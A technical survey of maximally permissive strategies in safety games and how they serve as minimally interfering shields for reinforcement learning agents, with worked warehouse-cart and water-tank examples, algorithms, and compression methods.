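# Maximally permissive strategies in safety games and their use as shields for reinforcement learning

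## Safety games, shields and what "most permissive" means

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. The agent has to make mistakes to learn. Most are minor, such as a delivery cart losing a few seconds on a slow route. Others are unacceptable even once, and an agent that learns only by trial and error cannot identify them until it has made them. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that even after training, learned behaviour comes without guarantees, which keeps it out of safety-critical applications.

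A shield restricts or replaces an agent's actions so that a stated requirement holds, both during learning and afterwards. A shield that never lets a cart move prevents every collision, but it also keeps the agent from learning anything. A useful shield blocks an action only when allowing it could make a violation unavoidable. This property is called minimal interference. Whether such a shield exists and whether it is unique are questions about games on graphs.

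### A cart in a warehouse

A safety game has two players, the system and the environment, who move a token along the edges of a finite graph. Each vertex belongs to one of the players, who picks the next edge when the token is there. A play is an infinite path through the graph, and the system wins if the path never enters a vertex marked as bad. The environment represents everything outside the system's control, including other vehicles, faults and chance. Treating all of these as a single opponent is deliberately pessimistic, because a strategy that wins whatever the opponent does also keeps the system safe when chance events go against it.

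Take a cart in a warehouse, and a graph of five vertices of which only the crash is bad.

| Vertex | Who moves | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| dock | system | wait (stay at the dock), drive (to the crossing) |
| crossing | environment | to the dock, or to the aisle |
| aisle | system | return (to the dock), shortcut (to the corner) |
| corner | environment | to the dock, or to the crash |
| crash | system | stay |

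The winning region, W, is the set of vertices from which the system can win whatever the environment does. In this game, W = {dock, crossing, aisle}. The aisle is in W because the cart can return from it. The crash is outside W, and so is the corner, because the environment can move from there to the crash and the system cannot prevent it. The corner shows why the theory is needed, because a filter that looked one move ahead and blocked the system's own moves into bad vertices would block nothing in this game. The only edge into the crash from another vertex belongs to the environment, and the cart has already made its mistake by taking the shortcut on the previous move.

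A deterministic strategy returns exactly one move each time. *Permissive strategies* (Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, 2002) uses nondeterministic strategies, which take the path so far and return a non-empty set of allowed moves. Such a strategy wins from a vertex if the system wins every play that starts there and keeps to the allowed moves. The strategy has finite memory if it needs only a finite record of the path, updated by a rule at each step. It is memoryless if the allowed moves depend only on the current vertex. The strategy σ\*, "wait or drive at the dock, return from the aisle", is memoryless and wins from all of W. "Drive three times, then wait for ever" needs a counter to track how many times the system has driven.

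### From the game to the learner

Work on reinforcement learning usually describes the same situation as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent's action in a state fixes a probability distribution over next states and a reward. The environment's vertices disappear into the probabilities. Suppose that driving leads back to the dock with probability 0.9 and to the aisle with probability 0.1, and that the shortcut ends at the dock with probability 0.99 and in a crash with probability 0.01. A policy gives, for each state, a probability to each action. The agent looks for a policy with a high return, commonly the discounted sum of rewards

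R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with 0 ≤ γ < 1,

in which early rewards weigh more than late ones. Where chance is involved, the agent maximises the expected value of this sum or, as Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, choose to do, its worst case over everything the environment might try.

Suppose driving and the shortcut each give a reward of 1, waiting and returning give 0, a crash ends the episode, and γ = 0.9. A policy that always drives and always returns has an expected return of about 9.2 from the dock. Taking the shortcut instead of returning raises this to about 9.9, so an agent that maximises expected return will settle on the shortcut and eventually crash. A large enough penalty for crashing would make the agent prefer returning, but someone has to guess how large it should be, and the agent still has to crash to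 learn about it. Brorholt and colleagues point out more generally that encouraging safety through the reward does not guarantee it.

Brorholt and colleagues turn the MDP into a game by keeping every transition with probability above zero and discarding the probabilities themselves. An outcome with a one percent chance then counts as much as a certain one, which rules out the shortcut. In practice, whoever builds the shield needs to know which outcomes can occur, but can be quite wrong about how likely they are. Brorholt and colleagues define a shield as a nondeterministic strategy on this model under which every run from the winning region stays safe. They apply it by deleting from the MDP all actions that it does not allow. Any policy in the remaining MDP is safe, including the poor ones an agent follows while it learns.

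### Comparing what strategies allow

Safety alone is not enough to identify a good shield. Let σ₁ be the strategy "always wait at the dock, return from the aisle". It is as safe as σ\* but nearly useless. *Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2016) shows that the problem becomes trivial if safety is the only requirement. It is then enough to check the controller that disables everything it can, because if that one fails, every other controller fails too. A second criterion is therefore needed to measure how much a strategy permits.

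Bernet and colleagues measure this by plays. For a strategy σ and a vertex v, they write Beh(v, σ) for the set of all plays from v, finished or unfinished, that keep to σ, provided that σ wins from v. If σ does not win from v, the set is empty, so a strategy gets no credit for plays that it cannot keep safe. A strategy σ′ then lies below σ if

Beh(v, σ′) ⊆ Beh(v, σ) for every vertex v.

In the warehouse, σ₁ lies below σ\* because σ\* also allows every play that σ₁ allows. Bernet and colleagues preferred the larger strategy for engineering reasons. A controller with several options can keep working when a temporary fault removes one, and a designer can later refine the controller while staying within the allowed behaviours.

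Comparing strategies by the actions they allow in each state, rather than by the plays they allow, gives a different result. Let σ₂ be "always wait at the dock, take the shortcut from the aisle". For a cart that starts at the dock, σ₂ is safe because the cart never reaches the aisle, and its plays are exactly those of σ₁. Yet σ₂ allows an action at the aisle that σ\* forbids, so it does not lie below σ\* in the state-by-state comparison. Although both strategies are safe from the dock, the union of their allowed actions is unsafe, because the cart may drive out to the aisle as σ\* allows and then take the shortcut as σ₂ allows. Ehlers and colleagues give a smaller example, a machine in which event c₁ can happen and then event c₂, with the requirement that c₂ never happens. One controller always blocks c₁ and permits c₂, and the other does the reverse. Each controller is safe, but their union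 is unsafe because it permits c₁ followed by c₂.

For memoryless strategies that win from the whole of W, the two comparisons agree on W, because a play can start at any vertex of W and so every action allowed there occurs in some play. Brorholt and colleagues work in this setting, where σ₂ does not count as a shield because it fails from the aisle. They can therefore define the most permissive shield as the one with the largest set of allowed actions in each state, and obtain it as the union of all shields. With memory, the union of two winning strategies can again fail to win. Suppose a strategy always waits at the dock and, at the aisle, returns if the cart has not yet been at the dock and takes the shortcut if it has. This strategy wins from everywhere in W, since a cart that has reached the dock stays there, but its union with σ\*, taken history by history, lets the cart crash.

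Comparing two strategies action by action is sound if the comparison covers only the histories that the smaller strategy can produce, and it is then equivalent to inclusion of plays. The definition that Ehlers and colleagues give for strategies on graphs is slightly off because it compares them at the histories possible under the larger strategy. Read literally, it makes σ₂ incomparable with σ\* for a cart that starts at the dock, since σ\* can reach the aisle, where σ₂ allows the shortcut and σ\* does not. Their results still hold as claims about behaviour. To prove that unions are safe, they first restrict each controller, at every history that it cannot itself produce, to the events that no controller can prevent.

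### Greatest and maximal

In an ordering like this, "best" can mean greatest or maximal. A greatest strategy contains every other winning strategy, so there can be only one, apart from different descriptions of the same plays. A winning strategy is maximal if enlarging it would always lose the guarantee. A game may have several maximal strategies, none of which contains another.

Bernet and colleagues give a game with no greatest winning strategy. The system owns all three vertices, a, b and u, and wins if the play visits u only finitely often. The edges are a→b, a→u, u→b, b→a and b→b. The system loses if the play repeats the loop a→u→b→a forever. A memoryless strategy can prevent this by removing either a→u or b→a and keeping all the other edges. Both of these strategies are maximal among memoryless winning strategies, but their union allows the loop to repeat forever. The condition on u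 is not a safety condition, because no finite part of a play can violate it, and objectives of this kind have no greatest winning strategy in general.

The literature uses "maximally permissive" for both notions. Wen and colleagues use it for the greatest strategy, which includes all winning strategies. Such a strategy is clearly unique if it exists, but its existence has to be proved. Ehlers and colleagues use the term for a strategy that cannot be enlarged. Uniqueness then needs a proof, which they give for safety combined with the requirement that the controlled system can always still complete its task. Calling the greatest strategy "most permissive" and one that cannot be enlarged "maximal" is less confusing. The distinction makes no practical difference in a safety game, where a greatest strategy exists, is memoryless, and allows exactly the moves that stay inside W. In the warehouse,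 this strategy is σ\*. Outside safety games, the distinction matters a good deal to a learner. Wen and colleagues confine the agent to a permissive strategy computed beforehand. If that strategy is the greatest, it is certain to include the best safe behaviour, which a strategy that is only maximal may exclude.

### Controllable and uncontrollable events

The idea of a least restrictive controller predates shields and comes from the control of discrete-event systems. The state of these systems, which include production lines and communication protocols, changes only when an event occurs, such as a part arriving, a machine breaking down or a packet getting lost. The founding paper is Ramadge and Wonham (1987), *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, although a conference paper, Wonham and Ramadge (1984), *On the supremal controllable sublanguage of a given language*,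 appeared earlier.

*The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), Ramadge and Wonham's survey of the field, describes a system by its language L, the set of all strings of events that it can produce. Events are either controllable, which means a supervisor can disable them, or uncontrollable. The supervisor observes the string so far and disables some controllable events. It never forces an event, so it resembles a shield that lets the agent choose among the permitted actions. For the cart, driving and taking the shortcut are controllable, while the environment's moves at the crossing and the corner are not.

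Which behaviours can a supervisor bring about? Let K be a set of strings, and K̄ the set of all their beginnings. Ramadge and Wonham call K controllable if

K̄Σᵤ ∩ L ⊆ K̄,

where Σᵤ is the set of uncontrollable events. In words: if a string is the beginning of something in K, and an uncontrollable event can follow it, then the longer string is still the beginning of something in K. No event that the supervisor is powerless to stop leads out of the set. The set of all crash-free strings of the cart fails this test. It contains the string in which the cart drives out, reaches the aisle and takes the shortcut, and the crash can follow that string whether the supervisor likes it or not.

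The union of controllable sets is controllable. If a string w begins some member of K₁ ∪ K₂, then it begins a member of K₁ or a member of K₂, say of K₁. Since K₁ is controllable, extending w by any uncontrollable event that can follow it gives a string that also begins a member of K₁, and therefore of the union. The same argument works for any number of sets, including infinitely many. The union of all controllable subsets of a given legal set K is therefore controllable, lies within K, and contains every other controllable subset of K. This union is called the supremal controllable sublanguage of K. If it is empty, no supervisor can enforce the requirement. For the crash-free strings of the cart, it consists of the strings without a shortcut, which are the plays that σ\* allows from the dock.

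Strings of events also avoid the problem of unreachable choices, because a controllable language contains only strings that can occur under control. Different supervisors may produce the same language. In the machine with c₁ and c₂, for example, disabling c₂ at all times has the same effect as disabling it only after c₁.

Ramadge and Wonham had reduced the question of whether a suitable supervisor exists to finding this largest controllable language, and their 1989 survey illustrates the result with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms. Each doorway lets through only the cat or only the mouse, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The animals must never share a room, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. The least restrictive solution needs only two internal states. While both animals are at home, either may leave, and the supervisor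 then locks the other in. If the cat is out, it may roam the rest of the maze, but if the mouse is out, it may visit only rooms from which it can get home.

Ramadge and Wonham valued the existence of a largest solution partly because it gives one natural candidate to compute instead of many incomparable ones. They also warned that this property is fragile and fails in extensions of their model with communication delays or simultaneous events. In reactive synthesis, the branch of computer science that derives controllers from logical specifications, researchers have mostly looked for any controller that meets the specification, rather than a most permissive one. Ehlers and colleagues attribute this partly to the field's original formulation and, more importantly, to specifications that require something to happen eventually, for which a most permissive controller may not exist.

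## Computing and storing the most permissive strategy

In a safety game, the most permissive strategy allows exactly the moves that stay inside the winning region W, so computing W also gives the strategy. The computation starts from the safe vertices and removes those from which the system would eventually lose.

### Striking out losing vertices

Begin with the set of all vertices that are not bad. Then apply two rules for as long as either of them removes something:

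- A system vertex leaves the set if it has no successor in the set.
- An environment vertex leaves the set if it has a successor outside the set.

The rules differ because the system needs only one good move at its own vertices, while at the environment's vertices a single bad move is enough to spoil the position. What remains at the end is W, and at each system vertex v in W the strategy allows

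σ\*(v) = {w ∈ W : the graph has an edge from v to w}.

Bernet and colleagues describe this procedure in their proof that every safety game has a greatest winning strategy. The order of removal does not matter, because a vertex that meets one of the conditions still meets it after other vertices are removed.

In the warehouse, the set starts as dock, crossing, aisle and corner. The algorithm removes only the corner, leaving the three vertices of W from the previous section. If something blocked the way back from the aisle, the algorithm would next remove the aisle, because its only exit would lead to the corner, and then the crossing, because the environment can send the cart from there to the aisle. Only the dock would remain, and the only safe choice would be to wait there forever.

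Rescanning the whole graph after every removal can take time proportional to the number of vertices times the number of edges. To avoid this, the program keeps a counter for each system vertex of how many of its edges still lead into the set. When a vertex leaves the set, the program goes through its incoming edges. It immediately removes any environment vertex at the other end, and lowers the counter of any system vertex by one, removing that vertex when the counter reaches zero. The program processes each edge at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph, O(|V| + |E|). When each action in each state corresponds to one edge, this is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of actions.

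### Why no winning strategy allows more

The strategy σ\* wins from every vertex of W. When the procedure stops, each system vertex in W has at least one successor in W, so σ\* always allows at least one move. All successors of each environment vertex in W are also in W. A play that starts in W and follows σ\* therefore never leaves W, which contains no bad vertex.

From every vertex outside W, the environment can force a loss. We can number these vertices in the order in which they were removed, starting with the bad ones. A system vertex was removed only after all its successors, so every move from it leads to a vertex with a lower number. An environment vertex was removed after at least one of its successors, so the environment can also move to a vertex with a lower number. The numbers cannot decrease forever, so play reaches a bad vertex after at most as many moves as there were removals.

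No winning strategy τ, with or without memory, allows a play that starts in W to leave W. The environment cannot leave W, because its vertices in W have no edges leading out. If τ allowed the system to leave, the environment could force a loss from the new vertex whatever the system did or remembered, so τ would allow a losing play. Every system move in a play that τ allows from W therefore stays in W, and σ\* allows it too. In the notation of the previous section, Beh(v, τ) ⊆ Beh(v, σ\*) for every v in W. Outside W no strategy wins, and both sets are empty.

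The proof also shows that σ\* needs no memory. The moves it allows depend only on the current vertex and its successors, yet it contains every winning strategy, including those that depend on the history of the play.

A learning agent uses this freedom when it explores at random and revises its preferences. It may choose differently each time it returns to the same state, so its play need not follow any fixed strategy. This is safe because every losing play in a safety game reaches a bad vertex after finitely many steps, and moves that stay in W never reach one, however the agent chooses among them.

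The argument fails for objectives that concern the whole infinite play. Bernet and colleagues note that a strategy that allows every finite beginning of an infinite play also allows the play itself. In their game with vertices a, b and u, the system can go round the loop through u any finite number of times and still win. But a strategy that permits every finite number of rounds also permits going round forever, which loses.

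### A water tank by hand

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A learner controls the inflow valve and is trained to save energy, starting without a model of how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The level must stay strictly between 0 and 100 litres. In each one-second step, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres, a closed valve lets in none, and 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three steps.

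The permitted actions depend on the valve's recent past as well as the current level, so Alshiekh and colleagues combine two finite automata. The abstraction tracks how the level can evolve, and the specification automaton tracks how long the valve has held its setting. The game is the product of the two, so each game state is a pair containing one state from each automaton.

The example can be solved by hand in whole litres. The level changes by 0 to +2 per step with the valve open and by −1 to 0 with it closed. Once the system opens or closes the valve, it must leave it that way for three steps. From 93 litres, opening the valve can raise the level to 93 + 3×2 = 99, which is still safe, but from 94 the level can reach 100, so the system may open the valve only at 93 or below. From 4 litres, closing the valve can lower the level to 4 − 3 = 1, but from 3 the level can fall to 0, so the system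 may close the valve only at 4 or above.

The system also needs a safe action once the three steps are over, and it always has one. After an opening, the valve can close again if the level is at least 4 and stay open if the level is lower. After a closing, it can open if the level is at most 93 and stay closed otherwise.

Keeping a setting that the system is free to change needs rules of its own. One more step with the valve open can add 2 litres, so the level must be at most 97. At 98 or 99 the valve has to close. One more step with the valve closed can cost 1 litre, so the level must be at least 2. At 1 litre the valve has to open. The complete strategy looks like this:

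| Valve | Levels in W | May be open in the next step | May be closed in the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed, free to change | 1–99 | at 93 or below | at 2 or above |
| open, free to change | 1–99 | at 97 or below | at 4 or above |
| open, one more step required | 1–97 | always | never |
| open, two more steps required | 1–95 | always | never |
| closed, one more step required | 2–99 | never | always |
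| closed, two more steps required | 3–99 | never | always |

The published shield has the same switching limits. It keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 and prevents it from opening when the level is above 93. The hand-made game has 6 × 99 = 594 states, 585 of them in W. Alshiekh and colleagues report 602 states, most of them winning. Their count includes a single error state for all violations and a single "paradise" state, in which the system has won because the environment did something that the abstraction rules out. One extra level per valve situation would explain the rest of the difference, since 6 × 100 + 2 = 602.

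Alshiekh and colleagues also show part of the game in which the shield has to block closing, even though closing might do no harm because the level could stay where it is for a step. The abstraction also allows the level to fall, and the shield must guarantee safety in either case.

### Three ways to get it wrong

The order of moves in the model affects which actions the strategy permits. In the tank, the system knows the current level when it sets the valve but does not know how much water will flow during the next second. Suppose a modeller instead lets the environment fix the coming flows before the system chooses. If inflow and outflow are about to balance, the model now allows opening the valve at 95 litres, because the level will still be 95 after one step and at most 99 after two more. A real controller has no such forecast, and if it opens the valve at 95, the level can reach 101.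 The opposite mistake, making the system choose before it has seen the current level, keeps the strategy safe but makes it less permissive. The system could no longer keep the valve closed when the last known level was 2, because the true level might already be 1.

In some games, the system and the environment act at the same time, so the system has to choose without knowing the environment's choice. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) proves that a greatest winning strategy for safety exists in this case too, and expresses it as a safety template, which lists the actions the system must never take in each state.

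The strategy for the tank is memoryless on the product, but its allowed actions depend on more than the water level. At a level of 95, if the valve is closed and free to change, it must stay closed. If it opened one step ago, it must stay open. If it has been open for a long time, either setting is safe. Storing one set of actions for each level requires combining these three sets. Their union allows opening a closed valve at 95, which can cause an overflow, and their intersection is empty.

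No other rule based on the level alone would help. Any such rule must choose "open" at 1 litre and "closed" at 99. If the valve starts open, the environment can raise the level one litre at a time until the rule first closes the valve. It then lets the level fall by one litre, where the rule chooses "open", so the valve reopens after only one step. If the valve starts closed, the environment does the same in the other direction.

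Alshiekh and colleagues identify when this extra state is unnecessary. If the specification only restricts each observation separately, as "never overflow" does, its automaton needs only one state besides the error state. If, in addition, the latest observation determines the state of the abstraction, the shield needs no memory of its own. This does not apply to the valve example because of its three-step rule.

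A filter that looks only a step or two ahead can lead the system to a state where it has no permitted action. The first round of elimination removes the states in which a required valve setting can cause a violation in the next step, such as 98 litres with the valve required to stay open. If the program stopped there, it would allow the valve to open at 95 litres, since the level can then rise only to 97, which is still in the set. At 97, however, the valve must stay open, and the level may rise to 99 with another step of inflow still required. That state has already been removed, so the shield has no action to permit. A second round removes 96 and 97 litres with two steps of inflow still required, along with 2 litres in the corresponding situation with the valve closed, and a third removes nothing.

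Vertices with no outgoing edges need separate attention. Bernet and colleagues adopt the convention that a player who cannot move loses, so a system vertex without successors should leave the set at the start. The fast version of the procedure can miss such a vertex, because it examines a system vertex only when one of its successors leaves. The program therefore has to look for counters that are zero before it begins. A safe environment vertex without successors, however, stays in W, because the system wins when the environment is stuck. If a modeller simply forgot to add its edges, the resulting strategy will be too permissive.

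### Choosing a small strategy

The most permissive strategy lists permissions for every state the agent might reach. A single working controller can cover far fewer states. In the tank, for example, suppose the level starts between 1 and 7 litres with the valve closed and free to change. The controller keeps the valve closed until the level falls to 1, opens it, and closes it again as soon as the three steps are over and the level is at least 4. Whatever the environment does, play visits at most 33 of the 585 states in W. This controller is safe, but it would be a poor shield because it would keep the tank nearly empty even if the heater were cheapest to run at 60 litres, and the learner would never find that out.

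In *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, Ehlers and Moldovan (2012) study how to find small strategies of this kind. They measure a memoryless deterministic strategy by its density, the number of system vertices that play can reach under it, since unreachable vertices need no entry. Computing the most permissive strategy takes polynomial time, but finding the sparsest strategy inside it is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose density is within any constant factor of the minimum. The problem is hard because choices interact. A move to an environment vertex makes all of its successors reachable, and each successor needs its own move, which may lead to new vertices or to ones the strategy already covers.

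The problem has a compact form as an integer program. Each vertex v gets a variable x(v), which is 1 if play can reach v and 0 otherwise. The program minimises the sum of x(v) over the system vertices, subject to three conditions:

- x = 1 at the initial vertex.
- For a system vertex v, the sum of x(w) over all w in σ\*(v) is at least x(v).
- For an environment vertex v, x(w) ≥ x(v) for every successor w.

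Using σ\* in the second condition loses nothing, because every winning strategy chooses its moves from σ\*.

Ehlers and Moldovan compare exact solvers with methods that need less computation, using games from the synthesis of controllers such as arbiters and traffic lights. The crudest method picks a random allowed move for each vertex. A better one goes through the system vertices in random order, deletes all the moves at each vertex, and keeps the deletion if the system can still win. The third solves the integer program with fractions allowed, fixes some variables at 0 or 1, and repeats until no fractions are left. The table gives average densities for five of the games, and its second column gives the number of system vertices that the most permissive strategy covers.

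| Game | Most permissive | Random moves | Random deletion | Repeated linear programs | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| demo-v17(5) | 3,029 | 1,851 | 51 | 26 | 25 |
| demo-v20(4) | 5,217 | 1,120 | 41 | 21 | 17 |
| demo-v16(5) | 2,569 | 2,109 | 323 | 218 | none within 600 s |
| demo-v18(3) | 6,273 | 5,477 | 338 | 254 | none within 600 s |
| demo-v22(1) | 353 | 314 | 201 | 201 | 201 |

Despite NP-hardness, random deletion took less than a second on all five games and usually came close to the best known density. The repeated linear programs did even better on the harder games, but took 93 seconds on demo-v18(3). Choosing at random from the most permissive strategy gives a safe controller, but rarely a small one.

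Ehlers and Moldovan also measure how many strategies the most permissive one contains, by adding up the base-2 logarithm of the number of allowed moves at each system vertex. For demo-v17(5) the total is about 4,343 bits, so the 3,029 vertices allow roughly 2⁴³⁴³ memoryless deterministic strategies, the sparsest of which uses 25 vertices. For the water tank the total is 186 bits, because the system can choose between two settings in 186 states.

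Memory can shrink a controller further. In demo-v22(1), which models a lift, every memoryless strategy needs at least 201 system vertices, while a learning algorithm by Daniel Neider found a controller with 13 internal states. These counts are not directly comparable, because the controller needs a response for each of the eight possible inputs in every state, but that still makes only 104 entries, about half of 201.

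### Keeping all the permissions in less space

A shield cannot use these savings, because it must keep the choices that a sparse strategy discards. It can still save space when many neighbouring states have the same permissions. For example, the table for the tank covers 585 states with ten intervals of water level, three for each of the two situations in which the valve is free to change and one for each of the other four.

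*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of compression for systems with continuous states. The tool divides the state space into a grid of rectangular cells and runs the elimination procedure on the cells. An action counts as safe in a cell only if it leads to safe cells from every point of that cell. A large cell therefore permits fewer actions, because one point where an action is unsafe blocks that action throughout the cell. In one test system, a player must keep a ball bouncing by hitting it, and on a coarser grid the shield becomes less permissive or disappears. A fine grid solves this problem but produces a very large table.

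The tool then merges neighbouring cells into larger rectangles. All the cells in a rectangle must allow the same actions, rectangles may not overlap, and a merge may not split an existing region in two. The resulting decision tree tests conditions such as whether the velocity is below 3, and it returns exactly the same permissions as the grid.

| System | Grid cells | Regions after merging | Time to compute the shield | Time to merge |
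|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 218 s | 53 s |
| Boost converter (an electrical circuit) | 136,800 | 571 | 1,430 s | 21 s |
| Random walk | 40,000 | 60 | 82 s | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s | 0.1 s |

The water tank in this table is a different model from the one above, with a pump and an outflow that varies periodically. Merging reduces the tables by factors of about 480, 240, 670 and 7. The method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest possible tree. A better choice of coordinates can save more space than merging does. When Brorholt and colleagues described the ball by its mechanical energy and velocity instead of its height and velocity, they needed only 1,300 cells, which merging reduced to 79 regions. The tool computed that shield in five seconds.

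The compression preserves every permission in the grid, but the grid may already allow unsafe actions. Uppaal Coshy finds the transitions between cells by simulating the system from sample points, and it can miss a rare transition, which makes the shield too permissive. Brorholt and colleagues ran each shield 10,000 times and saw no violation, which is good statistical evidence but not a proof.

Binary decision diagrams, which verification tools commonly use to represent large sets of states, are an alternative to decision trees. Each node tests a single bit, and the diagram stores identical parts only once. This sharing saves space, but a simple comparison can take many tests. For the tank, a decision tree can check whether the level is at most 93 with one test, whereas a binary diagram may need up to seven. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (Chakraborty,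 Dubslaff and colleagues, 2025) combines the two by using the tree's tests in a diagram that shares identical parts. On average, these combined diagrams had 77 percent fewer decision nodes than the bit-level ones, and ordinary trees had 73 percent fewer. The averages cover both permissive and deterministic policies, so they do not show how much smaller a shield in particular would be.

Some reductions are unsuitable for a shield. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a way to grow smaller trees that keep only one allowed action in each state, which preserves safety but removes the learner's choices. They also shrink their diagrams by allowing arbitrary outputs for states outside the original policy, which for a shield can include the states outside W. If a fault or an error in the model takes the system to one of those states, the compressed diagram will still return a set of actions, with no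 indication that the safety guarantee no longer holds.

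## Building the shield and checking that it interferes minimally

To work as a shield, the most permissive strategy must run alongside the learning agent, track what happens in the real environment, and list the permitted actions at every step. The standard construction, by Alshiekh and colleagues, solves a safety game built from the product of a specification automaton and an abstraction automaton, as in the water-tank example.

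### From two automata to a list of actions

The real environment may have infinitely many states, so the shield receives only a label for each state, from a finite set L. For the warehouse cart, the label is its location. Both automata read one pair (label, action) per step. The specification automaton has states Q and stays in a subset F of them as long as the requirement holds. The abstraction automaton has states P and a subset E of expected states, and it must stay in E on every sequence that the real environment can produce. It may also stay in E on sequences that never occur.

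In each round, starting from a game state g = (q, p) with q in Q and p in P, the environment picks a label l, the system answers with an action a, and both automata move, which gives the next game state δ(g, l, a). The safe game states are

(F × P) ∪ (Q × (P ∖ E)).

The system is therefore safe if the requirement still holds or if the environment has contradicted the abstraction.

In the warehouse, the abstraction needs three expected states. After the cart waits or returns, the automaton is in "home", where the next label can only be "dock". After the cart drives, it is in "crossing", where the next label is "dock" or "aisle". After the shortcut, it is in "corner", where the next label is "dock" or "crash".

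Contradictions must count as wins for the system because the environment player may pick any label. It could pick "crash" just after the cart has waited at the dock, even though a crash cannot happen then in the real warehouse. If such a move counted against the system, every state would be losing and no shield would exist.

The winning region W is now the largest set of safe game states in which the system can answer every label with an action that leads back into the set. In state g, after label l, the shield lists

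λ(g, l) = {a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W}.

In the aisle, the list contains "return" but not "shortcut". After the agent chooses an action, the shield reads it and moves to the next game state. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that gives the agent this list at every training step as a mask with one true-or-false entry per action.

Once the environment does something the abstraction does not allow, the game counts as won and the shield permits every action from then on. For example, if the cart is waiting at the dock and someone pushes it into the aisle, which the abstraction does not allow, the shield will then let the cart take the shortcut. This does not break the guarantee, which covers only environments that match the abstraction, but whoever runs the shield needs a separate alarm for such events.

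Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a shield that sits between the agent and the environment. It passes on any action in λ(g, l) and replaces any other with a safe action fixed in advance. The safety proof holds for every action in λ(g, l), so the replacement can be arbitrary. It may be the safe action with the lowest reward, or one that leaves the agent with only one safe action at the next step. The agent can make the choice less arbitrary by submitting a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

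### Why each block is necessary

The list λ(g, l) is never empty and play never leaves W because of how W is chosen, so the specification can be violated only if the environment contradicts the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield blocks only the actions it has to. For every blocked action, they construct an MDP that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, where allowing the action would make the specification unenforceable.

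Each state of this MDP, M′, is a pair of an abstraction state and a label. After each action, the next label is uniformly random among those the abstraction allows at that point. Every finite sequence of labels that the abstraction allows for the agent's actions, including the sequence observed so far, therefore has positive probability in M′.

Suppose the shield blocks an action a because it leads outside W. After a, the environment player can force a violation within some number n of rounds, using only labels that the abstraction allows, since any other label would let the system win. In M′ the labels are random, but in each round the probability of drawing the label that the environment player would have picked is at least 1/|L|, where |L| is the number of labels. Whatever the agent does after a, the probability of a violation is therefore at least (1/|L|)ⁿ, which is positive. Nothing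 observed so far distinguishes M′ from the real environment, so a shield that must be safe in both has to block a.

In the warehouse, the shortcut has a crash probability of one half in M′, although the real probability is one percent. The shield would block the shortcut even if the real probability were zero, as long as the abstraction lists a crash as possible.

"Minimal" is therefore relative to the specification, the abstraction and the assumption of a worst-case environment. The shield does nothing to prevent harms that the specification omits, and it enforces any unnecessary restrictions the specification contains. The abstraction determines what the shield must treat as possible. The water-tank shield keeps the valve closed at 94 litres because, in the worst case, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. In a building where someone always draws a litre per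 second, the level would reach only 97 litres, and keeping the valve closed would be unnecessary.

### What a coarser model costs

A cart stands on a raised platform of six cells, numbered from left to right. At every step it must move one cell left or right, and it falls if it moves left from cell 1 or right from cell 6. The other ten moves are safe. If the abstraction divides the cells into groups and records only which group the cart is in, a move counts as safe only if it is safe from every cell of the group.

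| Groups in the abstraction | Cells where the cart may move right | Cells where it may move left | Harmless moves blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| each cell separate | 1–5 | 2–6 | 0 |
| 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 | 1–4 | 3–6 | 2 |
| 1–3, 4–6 | 1–3 | 4–6 | 4 |
| all six together | none | none | all 10, since W is empty |

With two groups, the cart eventually shuttles between cells 3 and 4 forever, and an agent that starts on the left never finds a reward placed in cell 6. Yet this shield is the most permissive one for its abstraction, and the proof of minimal interference still applies to it. Each of the four harmless moves it blocks would be dangerous in some environment that fits the two-group model.

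A model can sometimes be finer than its labels. Suppose a sensor reports only which half of the platform the cart is on. A cart entering the right half must be in cell 4, so an automaton can count the cart's moves from there. From the first crossing onwards, the shield could then permit all ten harmless moves.

For systems with continuous states, the groups are usually the cells of a grid. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the grid model is also a shield for the continuous system, if it looks up the cell containing the current state. The theorem guarantees safety but doesn't address how many harmless actions are blocked because of the grid. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that finite abstractions supplied by users are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse.

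That criticism is too strong for systems with few dimensions, such as the bouncing ball, whose fine grid Uppaal Coshy solved within minutes. But the number of cells grows exponentially with dimension. At 100 intervals per dimension, two dimensions need 10,000 cells and four need 100 million. The 2019 framework avoids the grid by deriving a symbolic shield that covers only the region a trained controller tries to visit. This scales to more dimensions, but the shield is not maximally permissive because it does not cover safe behaviour elsewhere.

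Errors in a model learned from data can make a shield block safe actions or allow unsafe ones. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) builds the model from the agent's own experience during training. At first, the model has no transitions for most actions because the agent hasn't tried them. The standard construction would block these actions, because it finds no transition that leads to a safe state. Waga and colleagues instead send every missing transition to an extra state that counts as safe. This lets the agent explore, but the shield is only guaranteed to be safe once the learned model includes everything the real system can do.

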